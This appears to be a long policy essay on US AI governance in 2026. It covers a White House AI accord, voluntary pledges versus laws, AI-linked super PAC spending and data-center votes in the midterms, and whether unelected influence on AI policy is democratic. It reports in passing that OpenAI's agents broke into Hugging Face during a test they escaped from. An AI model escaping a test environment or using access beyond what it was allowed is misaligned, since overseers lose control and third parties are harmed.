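The accord's provision for an outside auditor could have come from several sources. Amodei had just proposed embedded evaluators, but the FRONTIER Act already provided for independent verification, and CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI had endorsed mandatory third-party reviews earlier in September. The provision is also weaker than Amodei's proposal. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord specifies neither a common auditor nor a testing method, and the accord's text does not guarantee auditors the same access as an employee.

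Another explanation is political. Trump disliked regulation but faced demands for it five weeks before the midterm elections. The accord, which he described as self-policing, let him show concern without a new law. Biden had also turned to voluntary commitments in 2023, before any comparable breach, so this response appeals to presidents with very different views of regulation.

The breach seems to have had the most influence on what the accord covers. The warnings may have made the accord easier to reach, since Amodei, Altman and Musk had already said publicly that the industry needed more caution. But the warnings did not bring about the slowdown Amodei had asked for.

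### Promises and laws

Companies write their own voluntary commitments and can withdraw them. Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023 and pledged to pause development if its models became too dangerous for its existing safeguards. It removed that pledge in February 2026. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

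Seven months later, Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. The two positions are compatible, because a company that pauses alone may lose its place to a less careful rival. That is why the employees asked for tools that would apply to everyone. Competition also makes a promise by one company alone unreliable, even a sincere one, because its leaders will be under most pressure to break it when competition is fiercest. A regulator can sometimes punish a company for misleading the public about its practices, but a company that openly drops a promise runs much less risk.

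Unlike a voluntary commitment, Illinois's SB 315 legally requires safety audits of frontier AI. A developer covered by the state law can't opt out on the grounds that a competitor has caught up.

| Commitment | Who set the terms | Who can enforce it | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pause pledge | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, which did |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic, then OpenAI | Nobody, though evaluators could report incidents | Either company, for itself |
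| White House Accord | The White House and six companies | Nobody in court | Any signatory, for itself |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The state legislature | The state | The legislature, a court or Congress |
| FRONTIER Act, if passed | Congress | The federal government | Congress or a court |

Trump called the accord "morally binding," which fairly describes its limits. A company that abandoned it would risk bad publicity and perhaps the president's anger, which could matter a great deal to companies that want government contracts and chip export licenses. But that anger depends on whether the president cares about the accord, whereas a law stays in force when an administration loses interest, even if officials then enforce it less.

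Laws are not permanent either. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would override the frontier safety laws of Illinois, California and New York, according to Trahan's office. In exchange, developers would have to publish risk plans, report incidents and submit to independent verification. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and campaigns for this model of verification, says the government would license competing verifiers and could revoke their licenses for poor work. The threat of losing a license would give verifiers a reason to be strict that auditors lack under the accord. Yet even Fathom wants the government to have more power to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent.

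One advantage of promises is speed. Amodei argued that companies should set standards voluntarily while legislators work, because AI is advancing quickly and laws take time. By mid-September, eleven bills from the June package had cleared a House committee, but none had reached the floor. A promise can also make a law easier to adopt if companies get used to audits, or weaken the case for one if legislators decide the problem is under control. The accord says only that it "may make sense to codify these steps" as the technology evolves.

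The accord has not stopped work on legislation so far. In November, members of both parties launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House, which plans to investigate AI malfunctions and advise Congress on a response. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan, who is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, wants to add disclosure and audit requirements for AI that helps build new AI with little human involvement. Such AI was the employees' main concern in July, and her proposal is the closest match so far between their letter and a bill. She could equally have taken the idea from Amodei's essay or Anthropic's research in June. Obernolte had not agreed to her changes.

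The companies are also still making their case. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) sets out principles for legislation and lists voluntary actions by Anthropic.

On December 3, officials and the six companies set dates for carrying out the accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. They have until January 31, 2027, to set minimum standards for their internal controls, so the auditors may start work a month before the standards are in place. Each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet by the same date. The accord gives the White House no power to fine a company that misses a deadline.

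## Advertising, campaign money and the 2026 US midterm elections

In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to reject the ten-year ban on state AI laws. Anyone who still wanted a single national rule needed to elect different members of Congress or give sitting members stronger reasons to agree. Within two months of the vote, a group of technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs with more than $100 million in initial funding.

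The lost vote is an obvious motive, but *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports another from Adam Kovacevich, head of the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, who said the founders were reacting to Anthropic's support for state laws. The two explanations are compatible, since the ban was meant to stop such laws.

In a December 2025 press release, Leading the Future (2025) promised to support candidates who want a "smart, clear, and consistent national regulatory framework for AI." Critics take this to mean blocking state laws. Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded a rival network, Public First, to back candidates who want to regulate AI (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). Public First wants more transparency from frontier developers and opposes federal preemption of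 state laws.

### Donors and smaller groups

Each network has one super PAC for Democrats, another for Republicans, and a nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors. Leading the Future's biggest named donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, who gave $25 million, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. OpenAI says it is independent of the network.

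On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million to the nonprofit Public First Action, and Dario Amodei personally gave $1 million to one of its super PACs, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Scripps News (2026) reported that the group had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, which would be double the Axios figure. Anthropic may have given again, or Scripps may have the share wrong.

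Anthropic gave money to Public First Action on the condition that the group not spend it on elections, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). That condition matters less than it seems, because a group with several donors can spend the restricted money on research and lobbying and the rest on elections. Public First Action passed nearly $10 million to its Democratic super PAC between April and June, and voters can't see who originally gave it.

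Smaller groups also took part. Meta started a super PAC, the American Technology Excellence Project, partly to counter state regulation. Guardrails Alliance, which Democratic organizers founded with support from tech workers, campaigned for AI safety rules and workers' rights. Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group, spent $6.5 million on candidates who wanted more regulation, according to the Associated Press (2026).

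### Why the totals differ

News reports give very different figures for the same two networks, mostly because they count different things. The table's figures for money raised come from Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) and the Office of Rep. Lieu. Its figures for total spending come from NDTV Profit. Its figures for direct spending come from Sledge's (2026) analysis of Federal Election Commission filings in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, as relayed by HR NEWS and others.

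| Network | Money raised | Total midterm spending | Direct spending on candidates by October 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Over $140 million by April | At least $54 million | $34.8 million |
| Public First | $80 million by the end of June | Over $63 million | $24.4 million |

The first column includes money the networks had not spent. In late October, Leading the Future still had $34 million in cash. The last column counts only money spent to support or oppose a particular candidate for Congress. It leaves out spending in the final week, staff, most issue advertising, and state races, such as the more than $2 million that Leading the Future's Republican arm spent on Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect. These omissions probably explain most of the gap between the last two columns, but Public First's $63 million is a figure from the group itself.

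Adding up committees' totals can also count the same money twice. Leading the Future's main committee transferred $10 million to each of its two affiliates between April and June. Adding the main committee's payments to the affiliates' advertising would count that $20 million as a transfer and again when the affiliates spent it.

CNBC used filings up to October 20 and included other groups. According to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, CNBC found that Leading the Future had spent about $34 million on federal candidates, while groups favoring stronger safeguards had spent about $39 million. These add up to $5.5 million less than CNBC's overall total of $78.5 million, but the gap makes little difference to the comparison. Leading the Future raised more than its rival, but the two sides spent similar amounts on candidates for Congress, and people who work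 in AI or invest in it supplied much of the money for both.

Neither side was among the biggest spenders of the year. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million, and Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, spent $166 million.

### Advertisements that avoid the subject

Most of the candidate advertising didn't mention AI, so it could not have changed anyone's mind on the subject. An advertisement for Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, quoted President Trump's praise of her, and one for Val Hoyle, an Oregon Democrat, said she was "standing up to big pharma," according to the Los Angeles Times (2026). Public First's network backed Maloy and Leading the Future's backed Hoyle, so both sides ran advertisements that didn't mention AI.

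A single network also sent different voters opposite messages about MAGA. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analyzed more than 300 online video campaigns. Leading the Future's Democratic arm told people in Utah they could trust Ben McAdams because he "fought back against MAGA," while its Republican arm called Chris Gober of Texas a "MAGA warrior."

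Such advertisements can still affect AI policy by helping to elect people who already agree with the donors. They may also make the winners grateful or other politicians afraid to oppose the donors. Kovacevich thinks the networks are partly "sending a signal to other politicians." Sending such a signal is closer to bargaining than to persuasion, and it doesn't require voters to hear an argument about AI.

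In February 2026 FLI launched an $8 million campaign, "Protect What's Human," to try to change what people believe. According to Combs, in *Protect what's human*, one advertisement asked whether the next generation will "be able to think for themselves," and another said that "our hands built America" and ended with a call to regulate AI. Megan Garcia, whose son killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot, endorsed the campaign.

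FLI had called for a ban on superintelligence four months earlier, but these advertisements were about children, work and dignity. Seismic's researchers had recommended a similar strategy of campaigning on concrete harms.

FLI's $8 million campaign spent about three cents per American adult, so the average person probably saw little of it. Support for more AI regulation rose by six percentage points between December 2025 and October 2026 in Navigator Research's polls, but in the same months OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and communities fought over data centers, which may also have affected opinion. FLI could have measured the advertisements' effect by showing them in randomly chosen cities and surveying people there and elsewhere.

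The industry's side ran persuasion campaigns too, though less openly. *Wired* reported in May that Build American AI, Leading the Future's nonprofit, was paying influencers to present Chinese AI as a threat. A month later a watchdog group, the Midas Project, linked the nonprofit to fake social media accounts. One, "@JonathanDoomer," posed as a critic of AI and posted memes promoting violence against it. Build American AI replied that the accounts were not a core part of its strategy. Voters who mistook such an account for a real activist's could come to think worse of everyone who wants AI regulated.

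### The Bores primary

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, as its first target. He had written the RAISE Act, which requires major AI developers to disclose their safety protocols and report incidents, and was running in the Democratic primary for an open seat in Manhattan. The network's Democratic arm spent about $8 million against him.

Public First's Democratic arm spent about $15 million to support him, though Sledge's count was $13.2 million. Rogelberg's figure of $19 million covers all the super PACs that favored AI safety, including Dream NYC, whose two largest donors worked on AI safety, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI. A super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million on Micah Lasher, another assemblyman.

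Lasher won on June 23 with about 39% of the vote to Bores's 35%. Leading the Future could claim to have beaten Bores, who wrote a major AI safety law.

That claim has two problems. First, Lasher had the support of the governor and the retiring congressman as well as Bloomberg's money, and observers had expected him to win. Second, the attacks may have helped Bores. When Leading the Future singled him out in November 2025, he "wasn't even close to frontrunner status," according to Weigel (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*. By June he and Lasher led the polls. The publicity, the $15 million or his own campaigning could explain his rise, and a single race isn't enough to distinguish their effects.

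Even if the spending caused Bores's defeat, it changed little about how the district's representative is likely to vote on AI. Lasher pledged to pursue the same regulation and said on election night that he would not take his cues from either company.

In the race where the two networks fought most openly over AI, the attack advertisements didn't argue for lighter regulation either. One attacked Bores over a super PAC that Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted crypto mogul, had used to support him in 2022. Its line "Is that really who should be shaping AI safety for our kids?" implied that someone should be. An advertisement on the other side argued for regulation, praising the RAISE Act by name.

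The stronger argument for attacking Bores is that it could deter other legislators from writing similar laws. Leading the Future is modeled on Fairshake, which spent heavily in 2024. A major law on stablecoins (cryptocurrencies pegged to an asset such as the dollar) followed. But Bores became nationally known and attracted $15 million in support, which might encourage other ambitious state legislators to write similar laws.

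Leading the Future also lost some support because of the race. After pushback from OpenAI's employees, Brockman backed out of giving a second $25 million. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would not give again.

### Forty-one wins out of 48

Leading the Future backed 48 candidates for Congress, and 41 won, according to NDTV Profit, which noted that two of the races were still uncalled. Public First's candidates won 10 of 17. A network can get a high success rate by choosing candidates who would have won anyway, so Leading the Future's higher rate doesn't show that its money was more effective.

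Suppose a group backs 40 candidates in safe seats, each with a 98% chance of winning, and eight outsiders, each with a 25% chance. If its money has no effect, it should expect 41.2 wins (40 × 0.98 + 8 × 0.25). If the money raises each outsider's chance to 35%, it should expect 42. Luck would typically move the total by about 1.5 wins, so nobody could tell from the result whether the money had worked.

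The same reasoning can explain Public First's lower rate. A group that backed eight safe candidates and nine outsiders would expect about ten wins out of 17. The win rate also depends on whether the group counts candidates who, like Bores, lost their primaries.

The percentages are invented, but Leading the Future did favor safe seats. Only 31% of the $7.4 million it had spent on general elections by late October went to competitive races. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* cites a *Wired* report that most of its candidates in competitive races lost. They included the Republicans Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Aaron Flint in Montana, who each received over $500,000.

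The largest loss was in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Leading the Future's Republican arm and a closely linked super PAC spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. NDTV Profit puts the figure at $4.1 million. Much of the money arrived in the final weeks, when her once-safe seat was already in danger, so her defeat doesn't show that the spending was useless or hurt her. Donors who help candidates in trouble will often back losers, even if their advertisements win votes.

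Primaries are a better place to look for an effect. CNBC calculated that about 74% of the AI groups' spending on federal candidates went to primaries. In a safe seat, the primary effectively chooses the member of Congress, and many voters know little about the candidates. Leading the Future thought its money had more effect in primaries. In Montana, Al Olszewski lost a Republican primary by 30 points after a Leading the Future super PAC spent $877,000 on his opponent, Flint.

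But Trump's endorsement of Flint, reported in Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*, could explain much of the margin. The network also chose which primary candidates to back, so its primary wins raise the same doubt as its wins in November. A fairer test would compare its candidates with similar ones it considered but turned down.

The winners may also disappoint their backers. Donalds endorsed state AI regulations that Leading the Future's donors oppose. McAdams, one of the group's top beneficiaries, wants "federal guardrails" and said AI could "destroy our kids." Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat who received nearly $600,000 in support, is closer to the group's position and stresses preserving innovation.

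Some of the members Public First supported have firmer views. Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, and Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047, both won seats in the House. They held those views long before Public First supported them, so the money may have helped elect them but did not persuade them.

Leading the Future may not need many loyal allies to block a federal AI law. A bill must pass the House, usually win 60 votes in the Senate, and get the president's signature, and opponents can stop it at any of these steps. Preempting state AI laws is harder for the industry, because that requires passing a federal law.

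### Whether AI money is a liability

Some campaigners think support from the AI industry now loses candidates votes. Data for Progress and Guardrails Action polled more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. About three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate who receives money from super PACs backed by AI companies or their executives (Common Dreams, 2026).

This is weak evidence about real votes. Respondents learn from the question where the money came from, which voters would rarely learn from an advertisement by "American Mission" about a candidate's loyalty to Trump. The question also leaves out everything else they might weigh, such as the candidate's party, and they can answer "less likely" without giving anything up. Guardrails Action also has an interest in the result, because it wants candidates to refuse AI money.

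About 85% of the poll's respondents were concerned about AI companies and technology executives spending money to influence the midterms, but roughly 72% were also concerned about money from AIPAC, a pro-Israel group. Much of the hostility is probably towards big donors in general. These concerns could also be a problem for Public First, because much of its money comes from people who build AI.

### The exit poll

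NBC's exit poll is the main evidence that AI influenced the election. In it, 56% of voters called the issue either "crucial" to their vote for Congress (23%) or a "major" factor (33%).

Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* describes the issue as data centers, while the Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* says it covered both AI and data centers. Neither wording isolates concern about frontier AI.

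Voters also didn't have to choose between issues to answer the question, and in other polls where they compared issues, they ranked AI much lower. Blue Rose Research had found that AI rose in importance faster than any other issue but still ranked 29th out of 39, according to Rogelberg's June article. In Wisconsin, a Marquette poll found strong opposition to data centers, but voters ranked them below the cost of living, immigration and the economy.

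Calling an issue important also doesn't mean that it changed someone's vote. Suppose that, of the 56 in every 100 voters who called the issue important, 53 would have chosen the same candidate anyway and three switched from the Republican to the Democrat. That would move the margin by six points, enough to decide many close races. The exit poll would have shown the same 56% if none of them had switched.

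CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans opposed a new data center in their area but predominantly voted for Republican candidates. Evidently, many people who disliked data centers stayed with the party whose president promotes them.

### Votes on data centers

In some places, people voted on data centers directly. Ballotpedia and CNBC counted 41 local measures to restrict them in ten states, including 21 in Ohio. Voters chose the restrictive side in all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota, where they rejected extra review of industrial projects.

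Other counts range from 33 to 43, partly because some were published before officials had finished counting votes and partly because trackers included different measures. The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), for example, includes a Kansas measure against a type of battery storage among its 40 successes. Despite these differences, the restrictions passed almost everywhere they were on the ballot.

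These votes avoid most of the exit poll's problems because people answered yes or no to a specific proposal, without having to weigh a candidate's other policies. Where a measure was binding, the result is as close to a true mandate as an election can provide. The places that voted weren't a random sample of the country, since measures are most likely to reach the ballot where opponents have already organized. But a national survey of 1,000 adults in August, by the researchers who wrote The Conversation's article, found that 65% opposed data centers in their communities, including 52% of Republicans.

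It is much less clear that these votes were about AI. When the researchers asked people to explain their opposition, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility costs. Only 13% expressed broad distrust of AI or the industry. CBS did find that voters who think AI does more harm than good are more opposed to data centers. But a town can ban a data center because it is noisy and uses a lot of water, and many of these towns might have voted the same way on a chemical plant.

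### Whether the result is a mandate to regulate AI

Several Democrats treated their victory as a mandate to act on AI. Representative Greg Casar called it an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake" and said the new House majority must make protecting Americans from "AI billionaires" a top priority (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). Carson of Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts."

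For this to be true of the election as a whole, AI must have changed how a fair number of people voted, and those people must have wanted roughly the same thing. Democrats had good reason to expect gains even if AI had not been an issue. The Straits Times' *US midterms* notes that the president's party typically loses seats in midterm elections and that voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran. One Republican super PAC blamed its candidate's defeat in Wisconsin on the war and the higher fuel prices that followed.

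Wins by Democrats who campaigned against data centers are weak evidence for the mandate claim. In a year when Democrats were winning widely, almost any theme they campaigned on would have a long list of winners. Supporters of the claim often list winners such as Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, and Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, which repeats the mistake of citing Leading the Future's 41 wins. A better test would compare Democrats who stressed data centers with Democrats in similar seats who didn't. If the first group gained more on the party's previous results, the issue probably helped.

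The Texas race for governor shows how hard it is to interpret individual results. The Republican governor, Greg Abbott, lost even though he had turned against data centers and announced that the state would stop issuing permits for them. Voters may have been punishing his party regardless of what he said about data centers, or they may have believed Hinojosa when she called his pause one "in name only."

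The best statistical evidence for the claim comes from the August survey. Among people who opposed data centers, 48% planned to vote for the Democratic candidate for the House and 25% for the Republican. Democrats are more likely to oppose data centers, but an association remained after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. They cautiously conclude that the industry's unpopularity may have hurt Republicans. The influence could also run the other way. Someone who had turned against Trump over prices might have come to dislike data centers because he promotes them.

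AI probably helped Democrats somewhat and may have decided a few close races. That is far from a mandate for a particular law, since voters who were unhappy about AI may have wanted very different things. In many races both candidates had turned against data centers, and few voters probably knew where either stood on preemption or outside audits. Rutinel has a better claim to a mandate than most because he made his work on AI law central to his campaign, but his claim is limited to one district in Colorado.

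The polls are stronger evidence than the election that the public wants AI regulated. In a CNBC survey, 52% of registered voters said companies should pause the development of advanced AI until Congress passes rules, while 32% said development should continue. Two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll thought AI would do society more harm than good. The industry can't claim that voters endorsed its position either, since the candidates it backed mostly ran on other subjects.

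Members of Congress will act on what they think voters meant, whether or not they are right. According to a syndicated article on NDTV Profit, Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, predicted that members will be "much more frightened" of going against voters on AI than of the industry's spending. Groups on both sides seem to expect the contest to continue. Leading the Future intends to spend again in the 2028 campaign, Guardrails Alliance says it will oppose the candidates the industry backs, and Tomorrow Together has put $1.1 million into researching how Democrats should talk to voters about AI.

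## Whether influence without a mandate is democratic

None of the groups that campaigned over AI in 2026 can show that voters chose its policy. Elected officials who claim a mandate rarely have good evidence for one either, so this lack of evidence alone does not make the groups' influence undemocratic.

### The myth of the mandate

In *The Pseudodemocratization of the American Presidency*, the political scientist Robert Dahl (1988) traced the idea of a presidential mandate to Andrew Jackson. In 1832, Jackson vetoed a bill to renew the charter of the Bank of the United States and won reelection. He later fired his Treasury secretary to hasten the bank's end, arguing that the president, unlike cabinet secretaries, directly represents the people. Earlier presidents had treated Congress as the people's representative.

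Dahl broke the claim to a mandate into steps. An election gives the winner legal authority and shows which candidate the largest number of voters preferred. A president who claims a mandate adds that a majority preferred him because of his policies, and concludes that Congress should give way when it disagrees. The vote count can't establish that his policies were the reason, because people may have voted against his opponent, or for one of his policies despite disliking another.

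Surveys can sometimes show why people voted as they did, but their results have offered little support for presidents' claims to a mandate. Stanley Kelley, whose research Dahl used, studied the landslides of 1964 and 1972. He found that large majorities of people who cared about the issue supported some of the winners' major policies, but no more than 21% of respondents named any one of those policies as a reason to like the winner or his party.

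In Dahl's view, an election gives a president and members of Congress the authority and opportunity to seek their policies by constitutional means, but it gives nobody the exclusive right to say what voters meant. By this standard, neither President Trump nor Representative Greg Casar can settle the argument over AI policy by claiming a mandate. But Trump didn't need one to sign his order against state AI laws, provided the order stayed within his legal powers, and Casar doesn't need one to press the new House to act on AI.

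An elected official therefore differs from an advocacy group or a company because voters gave the official power and can take it back, not because the group or company lacks a mandate.

### The case against unelected influence

A more careful objection to the influence of researchers, companies and donors has four premises:

1. Citizens should have equal control over major decisions, including how to govern AI.
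2. What people believe about AI affects which options they and their officials consider.
3. Some people have far more power than others to shape those beliefs.
4. Voters can't remove those people.

If all four are true, a small group has a share of control over AI policy that other citizens lack and can't take away.

Equal control requires more than equal votes. In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), Dahl included control of the agenda among the requirements of democracy, since people who vote on options that someone else picked don't fully govern themselves. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, a temporary ban on more powerful AI easily beat no regulation but lost badly to guardrails, so whoever picked the alternative largely determined the result.

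A reasonable standard for equal control is that citizens have equal votes and a fair chance to understand the options and propose new ones. It can't require everyone to have the same influence over what others think, because some people know more about AI or argue better, and a government could equalize their influence only by silencing them.

The power to shape beliefs is also limited. In the experiments on AI messages, warnings changed beliefs about AI much more than they changed support for regulation. Persuasion probably matters most on technical questions, such as the computation threshold in the European Union's AI Act, that a few advisers can settle with officials before most citizens have heard of them.

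There is little doubt that this power is unequal, since few citizens can fund a research center on an issue they think officials are neglecting. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) lists wealthy donors who fund research on existential risk. FLI, the group behind two of the open letters, began with $10 million from Elon Musk. Open Philanthropy, a foundation started by the billionaires Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, had given $196 million for work on potential risks from AI by December 2021. It also gave $55 million to set up CSET, the Georgetown center that studied how the press frames AI.

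In *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022), the political theorist Emma Saunders-Hastings argues that philanthropy can be objectionable even when it benefits people, because it can give donors power over matters that citizens should decide as equals. A donor who funds excellent research on AI, for example, still decides which dangers the researchers study.

Dependence on a few donors can also discourage criticism. In *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, Cremer wrote that she and Kemp had lost friends and collaborators in disputes over their paper, including one over whether potential funders would stop supporting them and their institutions. Her account shows that researchers feared losing money, which can be enough to keep people quiet, but not that any donor threatened to withdraw it.

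Voters can't remove a donor or the head of a company, just as they can't remove a newspaper editor or a union leader, but they can remove the officials who listen to such people. That protection weakens when every serious candidate depends on the same donors, or when nobody outside a committee knows whose advice it took.

### Whose values

Cremer and Kemp also object that the field's values are as unrepresentative as its funding. They argue that a "techno-utopian approach" has dominated research on existential risk. This approach combines transhumanism (the view that going beyond the human form has value), total utilitarianism (the view that we should maximize total well-being) and strong longtermism (the view that effects on the far future often matter most).

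An influential definition of existential catastrophe by the philosopher Nick Bostrom includes any permanent failure to reach "technological maturity." It would surprise most people that this definition covers not only extinction in a nuclear war but also a future in which people live sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major new technology.

The evidence that these values are rare is suggestive but indirect. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers favored consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. They also cite a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90% of whom were male. They acknowledge that nobody knows how many people in the wider population would accept transhumanist ideas.

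Unusual values matter less in judging whether extinction is bad than in choosing how to prevent it. A parent who has never heard of longtermism has good reason to want her children to survive, and Cremer and Kemp accept that very different moral theories can condemn extinction. But someone who thinks humanity must eventually build advanced AI to fulfill its potential will look for a safe way to build it, while someone without that belief may prefer not to build it at all.

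Cremer and Kemp complain that the field rarely considered stopping dangerous technologies. That criticism is now out of date, at least for AI, because the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in 2023 and for a ban on superintelligence in 2025.

### What advocates can say in reply

Advocates can point out that persuasion leaves the decision to voters and officials. A scientist who signs a letter about the risk of extinction from AI can't make anyone support a law, and people who find her argument weak can ignore it.

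This reply is good as long as people can judge what they hear. Manipulation changes people's minds by bypassing their judgment, for example by hiding who is speaking or exploiting a mistake they are likely to make. Whoever ran the fake account "@JonathanDoomer" hid their identity. People who saw its posts could still vote as they wished, but on the basis of false evidence.

Past reform movements also suggest that influence without a mandate can be legitimate. Campaigners against slavery began without one, and women who campaigned for the vote could hardly have won one in elections that excluded them. If lacking a mandate made influence illegitimate, no unpopular cause could legitimately become popular. But this argument also applies to bad causes, and it doesn't justify every method. A campaign that depends on a few donors also can't claim the public support that a mass membership would show.

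Experts have a more specific defense of their influence, which is that ordinary people can't evaluate every AI safety test themselves. Christiano (2019), in *Democracy, Participation, and Information*, considers the argument that democracy must work badly because voters know so little. A single vote almost never decides an election, so studying policy seems a poor use of a voter's time. In surveys going back about sixty years, 30% to 60% of people got basic political questions wrong.

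Christiano replies that people rely on others' knowledge all the time. A patient with a good doctor can choose a good treatment without understanding the chemistry. He adds that voters have used their power effectively despite knowing little. He cites the economic historian Gavin Wright, who found that the Voting Rights Act of 1965 substantially improved the economic fortunes of Black Americans and poor white people in the South.

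However, some people have better sources than others. Christiano notes that affluent and educated citizens know more about politics, and that politicians respond to them more. He proposes giving workers more say in how companies operate, partly through unions, which he thinks would also strengthen their voice in politics. A union could tell its members which AI bill would protect their jobs, while workers without a union may have to rely on advertisements.

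Experts' authority also has limits. Suppose they agreed that a project had a 1% chance of killing everyone. With about eight billion people alive, that is an expected loss of 80 million lives. Expertise in machine learning might help someone estimate that chance, but it wouldn't settle whether any benefit could justify the risk.

Physicists faced a similar problem with collider experiments that some feared could destroy the Earth. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2000), the physicist Adrian Kent objected that the acceptable level of risk depended on the personal standards of whichever scientists the facilities chose to consult. Those standards might not match the public's, or even those of risk experts.

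The same gap may exist for AI. O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2022), in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, surveyed 3,524 American adults and 425 students who had just completed a graduate AI course. The students, most of whom had worked in technical fields, were more supportive than the public of using AI but no more supportive of regulating it. The surveys date from 2021, and these students are not the scientists who sign open letters, but the results illustrate the researchers' concern that a debate confined to experts can exclude the people who see the most risk.

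A last reply is that rival groups check one another, but they do so only on questions where someone with enough money or members takes the other side. Public First and Leading the Future were evenly enough matched in 2026 that neither could easily dominate the other, but both depended heavily on AI money. Their donors can disagree fiercely about preemption and still share an interest in keeping options such as public ownership of the largest models off the agenda.

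### Nobody voted for AI either

AI companies also act without a mandate. OpenAI released ChatGPT without holding a vote, and Hugging Face hadn't agreed to take part in the test that OpenAI's models escaped from.

In a free country, a company needs no vote to sell a legal product, and scientists need no vote to publish a warning. If acting without a vote counts against those who warn about AI, it should count at least as much against those who build it. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, can't get every copy back, while readers can still reconsider a letter a year later.

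Leaving AI unregulated is also a policy, and voters haven't clearly chosen it. Cremer and Kemp offer a counterexample to the claim that new technology is inevitable, which people sometimes use to avoid the question. The United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supplies. A 1976 convention banned hostile uses of weather modification, and research on the technology seems to have declined afterwards. Weather modification promised far less than AI does, so governments probably found it easy to give up, and the example shows only that collective restraint is possible.

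None of this permits advocates to deceive people. If a company has imposed a risk on the public without asking, a misleading campaign against the company leaves the public with even less control.

### When an emergency justifies haste

People who think a disaster is close may feel that they can't wait for voters. Even Kelley's version of mandate theory, as Dahl quotes it, allows an emergency exception to its rule that governments should not make major changes the electorate has had no chance to consider.

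The exception is reasonable, because a government that waited for an election during an invasion might not survive to hold one. But the government still needs legal authority. Dahl points out that Abraham Lincoln justified his extraordinary measures in the Civil War by appealing to the Constitution. He could hardly have claimed a mandate, since most voters had chosen someone else in 1860.

Cremer and Kemp worry more about how leaders use emergencies. They use the term "Stomp Reflex" for the tendency of governments to use emergency powers to reassert their own authority. Their examples include the Patriot Act, which Congress passed 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the American president's power to launch nuclear weapons alone. They also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where executives had more emergency provisions, even after the researchers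 allowed for a disaster's size and severity. Countries that give their leaders such powers may differ in other ways, so the powers may not have caused the deaths.

Research on existential risk has produced its own drastic proposals. Bostrom has written that some future technologies might be so destructive, and so easy to use, that only constant worldwide surveillance could contain them. He imagined everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. His argument applies only if such technologies exist, but Cremer and Kemp fear that an aspiring autocrat would ignore that condition.

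An emergency claim should justify bypassing ordinary procedure only if the danger is likely to arrive before a legislature could act and the measure is likely to reduce it. Someone other than the person who gains the power should confirm both. The power should also expire, although expiry dates alone are weak protection, since Congress repeatedly renewed Patriot Act surveillance powers that were due to lapse.

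Current claims about AI do not easily meet the first condition. The Patriot Act shows that Congress can pass a law within weeks when enough members are alarmed. The Senate had already considered and rejected a moratorium when Trump issued his order on state AI laws, so it had not been too slow to respond.

Advocates who fear losing control of AI have mostly asked for laws, treaties and audits, which involve ordinary politics. Their warnings can justify asking legislators to hurry. If AI systems began improving themselves within weeks, the case for bypassing a legislature would be stronger. That possibility is a good reason to write emergency rules in advance.

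### Four tests

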